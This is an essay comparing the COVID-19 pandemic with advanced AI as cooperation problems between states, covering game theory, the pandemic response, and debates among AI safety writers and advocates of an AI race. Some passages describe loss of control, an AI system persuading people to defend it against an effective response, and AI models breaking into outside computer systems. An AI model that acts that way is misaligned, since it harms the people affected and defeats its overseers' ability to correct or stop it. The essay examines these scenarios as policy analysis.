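# Pandemics and Advanced AI Compared as Problems of International Cooperation

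## Cooperation problems, COVID-19 and advanced AI

International cooperation means that states adjust their conduct to one another, by treaty or by habit, to achieve results that none could achieve alone. States need it most where harm crosses borders. The virus that causes COVID-19 crossed nearly all borders in 2020, and states cooperated poorly against it, although no state wanted it to spread. Advanced AI, meaning general-purpose AI at least as capable as today's strongest models, also poses dangers that cross borders. The pandemic is recent and well documented, so it offers a basis for guessing how states will handle those dangers.

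The comparison is awkward because states want AI, unlike a pandemic. AI could bring them wealth and military power, private firms build most of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Two kinds of background help in judging how much these differences matter: why promises between states are easily broken, and a few terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

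### Agreements without an enforcer

A court can seize the assets of a company that breaks a contract, but no court has comparable powers over states. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a central authority rather than disorder. As Oye (1985) noted in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, states cannot hand final control over their conduct to anyone else, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Fear of a broken promise can therefore prevent a deal that would leave everyone better off.

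International organisations do not fill the gap. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, depends on its member states for money and information. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, wrote in Time (2024) that the WHO has never had the power to impose measures on anyone and does not want it.

States still cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, as Busby (2020) recalled in *What International Relations Tells Us about COVID-19*. But such an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it better to keep the agreement than to break it. Repeated dealings help, since a state can answer a breach today by withholding its own cooperation tomorrow. For this to work, according to Slantchev's (2005) lecture notes, *Public Goods and Institutions*, the parties must value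 the relationship, be able to see whether the others comply, be willing to punish a breach even though doing so hurts them too, and settle on the same deal where several are possible. The willingness to punish is often missing. For years during the Cold War, the United States pressed its NATO allies to pay more for the common defence, without success, because the allies did not believe that it would withdraw its protection.

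Some environmental treaties have a built-in punishment for leaving. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes how this works in theory. When a country joins, the other members cut their pollution further, and when it leaves, they cut less, which hurts both the country that left and the remaining members.

### Public goods and two dilemmas

A cooperation problem arises when parties each act in their own interest and produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Many of these problems concern public goods. A public good, such as the absence of a disease, is one that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one party's use does not diminish.

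Slantchev's example is pollution in the Great Lakes. Clean lakes are worth $2 billion each to the United States and Canada, cleaning up costs a country $1 billion, and a clean-up by either one is enough for both. On those figures alone the payoffs, in billions of dollars with the American one first, are these:

| Public good | Canada cleans up | Canada pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **US cleans up** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
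| **US pollutes** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each country would like the other to pay for the cleanup, which economists call free riding. But either would rather clean up alone, for a gain of 1, than live with dirty lakes. Each therefore has a reason to act if the other won't, and they disagree about which of them should do it.

Slantchev then adds a further cost, and it changes the game. If only one country imposes clean standards, its factories become less competitive and it loses $2 billion in trade. The lone cleaner now ends up with minus 1:

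| Prisoner's dilemma | Canada cleans up | Canada pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **US cleans up** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **US pollutes** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Polluting is now the better choice whatever the neighbour does, because it brings 2 instead of 1 if the neighbour cleans up and 0 instead of −1 if the neighbour pollutes. Both countries therefore pollute and get nothing, when they could have had a billion each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Bans on exporting face masks in 2020 were somewhat similar, since each government felt safer keeping its masks whatever its neighbours did, but the bans together disrupted the supply chains they all relied on. A public good does not by itself create a prisoner's dilemma, and the lake example became one only because acting alone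 carried a competitive penalty.

A trust dilemma is a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other does. Its other names are the assurance game and the stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives typical payoffs:

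| Trust dilemma | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who keeps hunting the stag, but doubt about the partner is enough to prevent cooperation. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the chance that the partner will do the same is above three in four, so at even odds a sensible hunter goes for the hare. Busby thought that pandemic control was at least as favourable to cooperation as the stag hunt, because the joint gains are so large, and therefore found the failure of 2020 somewhat puzzling.

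The parties may also have no common gain to achieve by cooperating. Oye calls this deadlock, a case in which at least one side prefers joint defection to joint cooperation, as when two rivals would both rather race in arms than limit them. Oye advises anyone who observes conflict to check for deadlock before asking why the parties failed to cooperate. That advice matters a good deal for AI, because which of these games states are playing depends on what their governments want, and governments do not publish how they rank the possible outcomes.

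### The COVID-19 record

Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in December 2019, and the WHO learned of it on 31 December. The fullest chronology is in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the report of an inquiry that the WHO's member states had requested. Chinese health experts did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing from person to person. On 22 January the WHO's emergency committee split over what to do. The director-general declared an international emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. This was the highest alert then available under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules, revised in 2005, that require states to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO. Most governments still waited, and the panel called February 2020 a lost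 month. By 11 March, when the WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic, 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases.

Once governments did act, many acted against each other, closing borders and outbidding one another for protective equipment. By 23 April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports, mostly of medical supplies, according to *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020), a World Trade Organization (WTO) staff note. WTO rules allow temporary export bans to deal with critical shortages, so many of these measures may have been lawful, but members are supposed to report them and only 13 had done so, counting the European Union as one. In March, a meeting of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, ended without a joint statement. American officials had insisted on the name "Wuhan virus", writes Welsh in *International Cooperation Failures in the Face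 of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In April, President Trump suspended American funding for the WHO. Vaccines later went first to those who could pay. *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that at the end of 2021 about 70 per cent of people in high-income countries had completed the initial course, compared with about 4 per cent in low-income countries.

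Scientific cooperation went much better. The virus's genome, sequenced by a Shanghai laboratory, was public by 11 January. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit fund, was sponsoring vaccine candidates from Moderna and Oxford University as early as 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. By June a British trial had shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone worked against COVID-19 and that hydroxychloroquine did not. European, American and Canadian regulators shared data while they reviewed the vaccines. Much of this cooperation happened below the level of governments, with no formal agreement between states.

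One reason for the contrast may be that anyone can use a published genome without taking it from anyone else, whereas a mask that goes to one hospital is unavailable to another. The divide is not clean, since vaccine research also relied on national money, above all some $14 billion from a single American agency by November 2020. But although no state wanted the virus, the worst quarrels of the pandemic were over things, such as masks, that every state wanted and could keep for itself.

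### Advanced AI as an asset

Advanced AI is also something that states want and can try to keep for themselves. American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they offer the best models that anyone can download and run.

Four American companies plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, equipment and other capital goods, though not all of it is for AI. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, reported plans for about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The 2026 total works out at roughly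 $2 billion a day, whereas Busby put the WHO's budget in 2020 at about $2.2 billion a year.

AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek, November 2026). Rivalry with China affects which limits on AI the US government will accept. Trump said in early November that guardrails on AI were acceptable provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters, November 2026).

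Slantchev defines a club good as one that its owner can withhold and that one person can use without leaving less for others, like cable television. An AI model that a company runs on its own computers is nearly a club good, except that the limited supply of chips restricts how much it can be used at once. A government whose firms own such a model can enjoy much of the benefit while excluding its rivals, which it could never do with the eradication of a disease.

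### Three dangers and the question they raise

The dangers attached to this asset do not all fall on the same people, and so they call for different kinds of cooperation.

Misuse is the use of an AI system to do deliberate harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or designing a pathogen. Most governments want to stop criminals and terrorists from doing this, and in those cases the problem resembles disease control. Safeguards in one country are of limited use if the same capability is available without safeguards in another, so cooperation means common minimum standards and quick warnings. Governments that carry out their own cyber espionage and sabotage will be less keen on some of those standards than on others.

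Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. If that happened on a large scale, the country that built the system might suffer along with everyone else. States that believed this would have a reason to limit AI development together and to share methods for keeping AI systems under control, even with a rival, while states that did not would see only the disadvantages of restraint. Cooperation therefore depends heavily on whether states agree about the danger. After its first weeks, the pandemic did not raise this factual dispute in the same form, because people were visibly dying of the virus.

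A sudden shift of power between states differs from the other dangers because some states may want it. If one country's AI could give it a decisive military or economic lead, its rivals would fear that outcome, but its own government might be working towards it. The cooperation that could prevent such a shift resembles arms control, with limits that bind both sides and some means of checking compliance. Preventing it can also conflict with reducing the other dangers. For example, spreading the strongest models widely would even out the balance of power, but it would also make them available to more people who might misuse them.

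The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguished free riders from foul dealers. A free rider benefits from what others contribute and leaves them somewhat worse off. A foul dealer exploits others' cooperation so that they end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Pettit's main example is disarmament in which a single party keeps its weapons. A government that neglects its disease surveillance is mostly a free rider. A government that secretly kept building more powerful AI while its rivals stopped could be a foul dealer. A state that fears a foul dealer has much more reason to refuse an agreement than a state that merely resents doing other countries' share of the work.

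A virus is a harm that no state wants, whereas AI is an asset with possible harms, so explanations of the failure against COVID-19 may not all apply to AI. Welsh lists several that scholars have proposed: sharper geopolitical competition, badly designed institutions, states' unwillingness to share information in time, populist distrust of experts, and nationalist pressure to look inward. Each is relevant to AI only if the condition it names also holds there, and that condition could make cooperation harder or easier. Both problems lack an enforcer, but so did smallpox, which states eradicated. The lack of an enforcer alone therefore cannot explain what went wrong in 2020 or determine what will happen with AI.

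## Does failure against a virus predict failure against AI?

By mid-2020, people who worry about AI were drawing opposite lessons from COVID-19. Pessimists held that the pandemic was the easier test, because nobody wanted the virus to spread, and that governments that failed it would fail the harder one too. Optimists replied that a pandemic is difficult in ways that AI is not, and that governments had done less badly than the pessimists thought. Most of this argument took place informally, in blog posts and the comments under them, but several participants made predictions, some of which can now be checked.

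### Wasted chances

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), a post by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, is about a gradual transition to very powerful AI, known in the field as a slow takeoff. Krakovna uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve four years of growth averaging about 19 per cent a year.

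Those who prefer a slow takeoff usually argue that it gives institutions time to learn from mistakes with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree that there is a serious problem before it is too late. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered the same chances and that most institutions wasted them.

Governments had learned useful lessons from the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease, but these lessons did not carry over well to COVID-19 because people without symptoms could spread it. Safeguards that worked on earlier AI systems may likewise stop working on general AI if it differs from them. A follow-up comment from the time of the Omicron variant adds cases in which governments ignored lessons that were only months old. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, and Canada and Britain imposed travel bans against Omicron when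 it was already spreading at home.

Most Western governments did not use February 2020 to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing, even though specialists had been predicting a coronavirus outbreak for years. Krakovna took this failure as a bad sign for less tangible risks, such as those of advanced AI, because the precautions were cheap and the danger of epidemics was well known.

Agreement also came late. In March 2020 people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu, and anyone who acted in time had to do so before most others agreed, at the risk of seeming hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where those who dismiss the danger come across as prudent sceptics and can say that each new advance isn't real AI. She doubted there would be a consensus before general AI arrived.

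Her examples mostly concern what governments did at home. Any state could have stocked masks or expanded testing without another state's agreement. A government that neglects its own stockpiles may well be a poor treaty partner, but that claim needs its own evidence.

In a comment on Krakovna's post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, predicted that AI risk would become politicised and that a dangerous AI system would easily find human allies who would help prevent an effective response. This goes further than Krakovna's argument that institutions are slow. Unlike a virus, an AI system can persuade people to defend it, and one that people use and profit from has defenders from the start. Dai also thought it unrealistic to count on better institutions, because political dysfunction is so well known that people would already have made any easy fixes.

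### Dangerous virus research as a practice run

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, was more interested in what governments did after the outbreak. A warning shot is a harm that reveals a danger while there is still time to prevent a worse one, and COVID-19 was an enormous warning shot about pandemics. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) recalled advising effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, to treat the pandemic as practice for AI. He had told them in early 2021 that if they could not get the world to ban risky gain-of-function research after a pandemic, they would not get it to coordinate on AI. By October 2022 he judged that they had achieved approximately nothing.

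Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other disease agents so that they spread more easily, cause worse illness or infect new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Some people suspect that a laboratory accident started the pandemic, though nobody has settled the question. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even a remote chance of this should have been enough for a ban on the riskiest work. They added that few researchers did such work and that society had gained almost nothing from it.

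Gain-of-function research resembles AI more closely than the virus does, because some people want it. The scientists get publications and grants, and their governments get knowledge that may help with vaccines. Those who do and fund the research benefit first, while an accident could kill people anywhere. As with advanced AI, experts disagree about how likely an accident is, and those who know most about the research are often the ones doing it. A government may fail to stop this research because it values the results, whereas it may fail to stop a virus because it lacks skill or attention.

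The benefits of AI are far larger, though, and that difference is the main strength of Soares's argument. He sarcastically estimated the economic forces behind gain-of-function research at half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool. Governments often fund the work and could stop. With AI, a huge industry wants to press ahead, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

In the comments on Soares's post, Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked into past bans and found that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, ozone-destroying CFCs had good substitutes, and few people were set on cloning humans. Another commenter, LawrenceC, replied that AI research is far more useful than many of the military technologies that states have failed to ban, and that it makes money,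 whereas weapons cost money to maintain. AI might therefore be a harder problem than any that states have solved by coordinating. The rule that unwanted things are easy to ban is plausible, but it rests on a handful of cases that commenters recalled from memory.

One objection to the comparison is that governments had not blamed gain-of-function research for COVID-19 when Soares wrote. A commenter under his post understood the official view to be that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which gave governments no reason to ban the research. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that American laboratories escaped new restrictions after COVID-19 because the virus did not come from them, and predicts that AI research would come close to shutting down if the media could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company's AI lab. Rob Bensinger, who defended Soares,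 pointed out that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which would help wherever the next virus came from.

Blame may not be clear in the case of AI either. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis, considers a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help. The pathogen might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it, and the obvious response would be to use more AI to defend against the next pandemic. A disaster leads to limits on AI only if people blame AI for it and conclude that they want less AI.

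### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most developed answer to Krakovna. He first argued that the pandemic had caused problems that recent epidemics had not, such as worldwide supply shortages. He expected less novelty from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its underlying causes would change little as systems grew more powerful, he thought, so people could work on them early.

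Raemon, another commenter, was surprised that anyone could expect fewer new problems from something as unprecedented as AI, and said that governments had failed in 2020 at problems that were already well understood. Krakovna added that anyone expecting a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen a shortage of masks. Shah conceded that novelty could not explain the failure, since governments had failed even at known problems, but he stood by his other points.

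One of these was speed. Most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That is too slow for an epidemic, but in a slow takeoff governments would have years to make the relevant decisions. Shah acknowledged that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes governments decide quickly, so they could have years and not use them. Krakovna added to this concern in a reply to someone else. She compared the 2020 response to an AI transition that takes months, and said a slow takeoff is better compared to the preparations before 2020, for which governments had had decades.

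Shah also thought that harm from AI could be prevented at its source, because developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and decline to deploy a stronger one that would fail dangerously, whereas no government can stop dangerous viruses from evolving. Krakovna answered that governments can make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with the wild animals that carry viruses and by making laboratories safer. Shah agreed, but replied that governments could not eliminate pandemics, and that it was unclear whether they had done especially badly at prevention given what they knew before 2020. Soares's argument is relevant here because stopping dangerous research is a way to prevent harm at its source, and governments were still funding such research in 2022.

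Shah's last point was that people had reduced deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they might have been, so anyone who extrapolates directly from the pandemic should expect humanity to avoid the worst effects of AI but suffer some pretty bad ones. He did not endorse this reasoning, but offered it to people who infer failure with AI directly from failure in the pandemic. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later post that looks back on the whole pandemic, endorses similar reasoning and predicts a middling response, because the median outcome is what usually happens. A commenter asked what use that is if humanity dies in the median outcome. A half-successful response to a virus leaves most people alive, but nobody knows whether a half-successful response to losing control of AI would.

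Shah was only moderately hopeful about cooperation itself. He was willing to defend the claim that the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff was under 80 per cent, and probably under 50, based only on the argument that people could coordinate not to build AI if making it safe turned out to be impossible.

### From an easier case to a harder one

A government can be bad at one task and good at another that looks harder, because its tasks differ in many ways at once, including who profits, which agency is in charge and how many people have to go along. A person who cannot lift 50 kilograms cannot lift 100, but those tasks differ only in weight. Daniel Kokotajlo made this objection in a comment on Soares's post, adding that COVID-19 is just one example and not overwhelming evidence. Given that evidence, he thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance that governments would behave sensibly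 about AI.

A commenter called Mau offered nuclear weapons as a possible counterexample. They have spread very slowly, although states have had much stronger reasons to acquire them than anyone has to do gain-of-function research. If limiting their spread was harder than restricting that research, then governments succeeded at a harder task than the one they failed at. LawrenceC thought nuclear weapons were a special case, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and had enough leverage over smaller states to do it. Mau guessed that a vivid AI disaster would give the United States and China a similar incentive.

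Another commenter, Vaniver, fell back on the weaker claim that failing at something easy is surely some evidence of being unable to do something hard. Mau agreed but said this was a long way from showing that policy would probably fail. Some invented numbers show how both can be right. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that governments are capable of handling global risks. Capable governments would pass a pandemic test 80 per cent of the time and an AI test 50 per cent of the time. Incapable ones would pass the pandemic test 30 per cent of the time and the AI test 5 per cent of the time. The chance of success with AI is then 27.5 per cent. If governments fail the pandemic test, the chance that they are capable drops from 50 to 22 per cent, and the chance of success with AI drops to 15 per cent.

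In this example, a single failure nearly halves the odds, which is a serious drop but far from proof. The drop assumes that one general capability decides both results. If success with AI depends on other things, such as what rival governments want from it, the pandemic hardly changes the estimate. It should also make little difference to anyone who already thought governments incapable. Dai had been pessimistic before 2020, and Krakovna told him that the pandemic had changed her views only slightly.

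It is also uncertain whether the test Soares had in mind ever took place. He wrote of a valiant effort to improve policy on biological risks, but commenters could not name any effective-altruist project aimed at gain-of-function research. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* reports a vague memory that leading biosecurity specialists had not put much effort into a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. If few people pushed for a ban, the lack of one is weak evidence about how governments respond to pressure.

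The natural remedy for reasoning from one case is to look at more cases. A critic commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Soares's post listed times when governments had taken strong or sensible action: after the September 11 attacks, before the Y2K computer bug, in tracking asteroids, and in the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states to secure and dismantle weapons. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives examples of faster responses. American aviation authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, and Singapore contained SARS within 11 weeks. In most of these cases, though, one government acted within its own borders, and only Nunn-Lugar required former enemies to work together.

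A defender of Soares answered that all such cases were easier than AI, which would require governments to perform better than they ever have. That reply shifts the disagreement from COVID-19 to the difficulty of AI. If AI is that hard, the pessimistic conclusion would hold even if governments had handled the pandemic as well as they handled Y2K. The pandemic alone cannot establish that conclusion if AI is easier than the defender claims.

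Estimates from the time suggest that COVID-19 had done little to settle the question. Commenting on Soares's post, elifland put the chance that warning shots would turn a disastrous future into a flourishing one at 0.66 per cent. That was the product of four guesses: 75 per cent that a warning shot happens, 50 per cent that safety advocates have a good plan ready, 35 per cent that they have the influence to carry it out, and 5 per cent that the plan is enough. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot unlikely, at under 10 per cent, but his figures implied a 56 per cent chance of success if one came, compared with less than 1 per cent on elifland's. Larsen largely shared Soares's view of governments but was counting on AI researchers to change course. Shah and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, also hoped that warning shots would change what AI companies do.

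No systematic comparison existed in 2022, and there may still be none. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes what makes a warning shot lead to effective change among its open research questions, and calls for historical case studies.

### Where AI may be the easier problem

The pessimistic inference holds only if AI is a harder problem than a pandemic in every respect that matters, or at least much harder on balance. In some respects it may be easier. A virus copies itself, but the most advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. Mau noted that the supply chain for these chips runs through chokepoints in a few countries, so a few governments could shape what everyone does with AI, at least for a time. There are also few leading AI powers.

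Limiting advanced AI would also require fewer people to change their behaviour. In 2020 governments needed billions of people to stay at home or wear masks, and any country that failed to contain the virus could reinfect the others. Limits on AI would fall mainly on a small number of companies and their suppliers. LawrenceC made a related argument that banning gain-of-function research would be easier than managing a pandemic, which requires getting many things right.

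LawrenceC also believed that the American government took AI more seriously than COVID-19, as a matter of national security, and already had tools it was accustomed to using, such as sanctions and spending on computing. The commenter quanticle doubted that this helps, since a government that takes AI seriously in order to beat China may build the dangerous system sooner. Taking AI seriously could help if governments came to fear the technology itself more than being second, because each might then prefer restraint as long as the others showed it.

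Control over chips may weaken with time, because better software can get more out of the same hardware. The defender of Soares quoted Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear weapons, whose spread a few powers could limit because uranium and centrifuges were hard to get. More powerful AI also brings more wealth, up to a danger threshold that nobody can locate in advance. This tempts governments to keep advancing AI in a way that neither viruses nor nuclear weapons tempted them.

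### The predictions in late 2026

The clearest change since 2022 came in Soares's own test case, when the United States banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines this research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment, where the work could seriously harm society. In the National Institutes of Health's announcement of the policy (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition. In 2022, almost four years before the ban, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had asked whether restrictions within the next year would change Soares's estimate of how much warning shots help.

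The ban is narrower than the one he had in mind. It covers only federal money, and the policy notes that stopping all such research by American institutions would take new legislation. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, and the policy only sets up a group to monitor developments in research that combines biology with AI. The United States encourages other countries to stop, and the US health department's *Joint Statement* (2026) invited them to join in, but the invitation does not bind them. The policy's firmest international provision denies federal money to research in "countries of concern", which reduces joint work with rivals but does not limit what they do.

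The history of the ban partly supports both camps. The United States stopped funding such research in 2014, after an uproar over it in 2011, but as Vaniver recalled, the moratorium did not last. In May 2024 officials released a framework meant to balance benefits and risks. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes the long technical dispute that produced it. The Trump administration replaced the framework, and CIDRAP reported that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the new policy would impede the response to future outbreaks. So a warning shot eventually changed policy over the objections of people in the field, which Soares's readers had reason to doubt in 2022. But the change came more than six years after the first cases, which is a very long time at the current pace of AI development.

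The ban is also weak evidence about cooperation. The United States loses little if it stops making viruses more dangerous while others continue, and it removes one source of accidents. A country that stopped developing AI alone might hand the lead to a rival. The ban shows that a government can restrain its own scientists, but not whether it would accept restraint that depends on trusting other countries. Soares's claim was about global coordination, and on that he has been right so far. Even so, he now argues for a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research, according to the host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast on which he appeared.

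His complaint about preparedness has also held up fairly well. In 2022 some of his readers thought "approximately nothing" too harsh, because smaller sums were still under discussion after Congress dropped a plan to spend $30 billion on preparedness. Four years later, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* still found surprisingly little investment in stockpiles, wastewater monitoring, cleaner indoor air and similar measures, even after a pandemic that had killed between 15 and 35 million people.

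Shah was right that governments would have years. More than six have passed since his exchange with Krakovna, and some governments have used the time to prepare. In February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in April Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But these preparations are national, and no binding international agreement limits the development of advanced AI. Shah also worried that the years might pass without a crisis to force a decision, and that worry looks at least as accurate as his hope.

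Krakovna told a commenter in 2020 that she expected a steadily growing share of people to take the danger seriously, but no widespread consensus until late. That is close to what has happened. By the end of August 2026, after AI models had broken into outside computer systems, 1,370 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement warning that AI development might outrun their ability to understand or control it. The figure comes from *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on New York's city council.

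Dai's forecast of politicisation is harder to judge. The pandemic did become partisan. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reported that Anthony Fauci, a leading figure in the American response to COVID-19, declined to answer dozens of questions at a Republican-led Senate hearing the day after the funding ban became public. AI risk is now a political issue too, but Borelli's article does not fit a simple party split, since Borelli asks a Republican administration for compulsory reporting of AI incidents and possibly for speed limits on development.

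Borelli accepts the comparison with gain-of-function research and calls the AI break-ins a version of "lab leaks". He supports the ban on funding the virus research, but he would not support a ban on AI under any circumstances. He thinks slower American progress would be futile unless China also slowed down.

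## Views on which AI is not a common threat

Krakovna, Soares and Shah disagreed about whether governments would cooperate on AI, but all three assumed that they should. Borelli's remark that slowing down is futile unless China does the same reflects a different view, that AI is above all an asset and the worst outcome is a rival getting it first. Another group of researchers also gives cooperation between states a small role, because they expect AI to change the world only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it, which would leave most of the work of limiting its harms to domestic institutions. If either group is right, the lack of an AI treaty is a different kind of failure from the quarrels of 2020, if it is a failure at all.

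### The case for racing

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He thought it strikingly plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would exist by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then take over AI research and squeeze a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. That would produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all fields.

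One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligent systems would also do military research, and might complete a century's worth in less than a decade. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but was 20 to 30 years behind in technology. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find the enemy's submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had left.

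The analogy works better for a lead of years than for one of months. If military research runs at ten times its usual pace, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly how far behind Iraq was, but a two-month lead equals only 20 months. Aschenbrenner still thinks a few months might be enough. He assumes AI could go from roughly human to far superhuman ability in that time, and might then cripple an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons.

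He argued that China could catch up once its leaders grasped what AGI would mean, not that it was already racing. It could make adequate chips, it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He also argued that a dictator who won the race might hold power permanently, because an obedient robotic army and police force would remove the threat of coups and revolts that past dictators faced.

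Aschenbrenner calls an international AI safety treaty "fanciful", though he worries about losing control of AI and about terrorists getting new weapons. He also thinks developers may have to stop for six months at the critical moment to check that their systems are safe. But governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it, he argues, would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good, so each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the others to. He adds that climate treaties have struggled with a much easier problem. He thinks safety depends instead on the United States having a large enough lead. A two-year lead would let it spend some of that time making AI safe and then enforce rules on everyone else, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation, while a two-month lead would leave it no margin.

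Aschenbrenner's argument describes a prisoner's dilemma more than a deadlock. He considers a neck-and-neck race the most dangerous situation, so he does not prefer it to joint restraint, but he doesn't believe joint restraint is achievable. Given that belief, refusing to hold back is ordinary prudence, much like keeping one's own face masks in March 2020.

Within months, a US congressional advisory body took a similar view. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission issued 32 recommendations, the first of which, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission also called the US and China "neck and neck". However, it was describing critical technologies in general, and the leader varied by technology,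 so the phrase does not show that China was level with the US in pursuing AGI.

The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and said it was pursuing global AI dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's declaration in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though he sounded more open to guardrails by November. American policy has been less single-minded than these slogans. The administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on chips, and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to sell China the means to catch up if it really believed that a lead of a few months would decide the balance of power.

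Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a more cautious version of the case, a strategy from the research organisation RAND. RAND seeks American advantage but admits that nobody knows how AI will develop. It would therefore have the United States spend money now to keep its options open, including on technology to verify possible agreements. A government that followed this advice could switch to cooperation later, whereas Aschenbrenner's advice would prepare it for little except winning.

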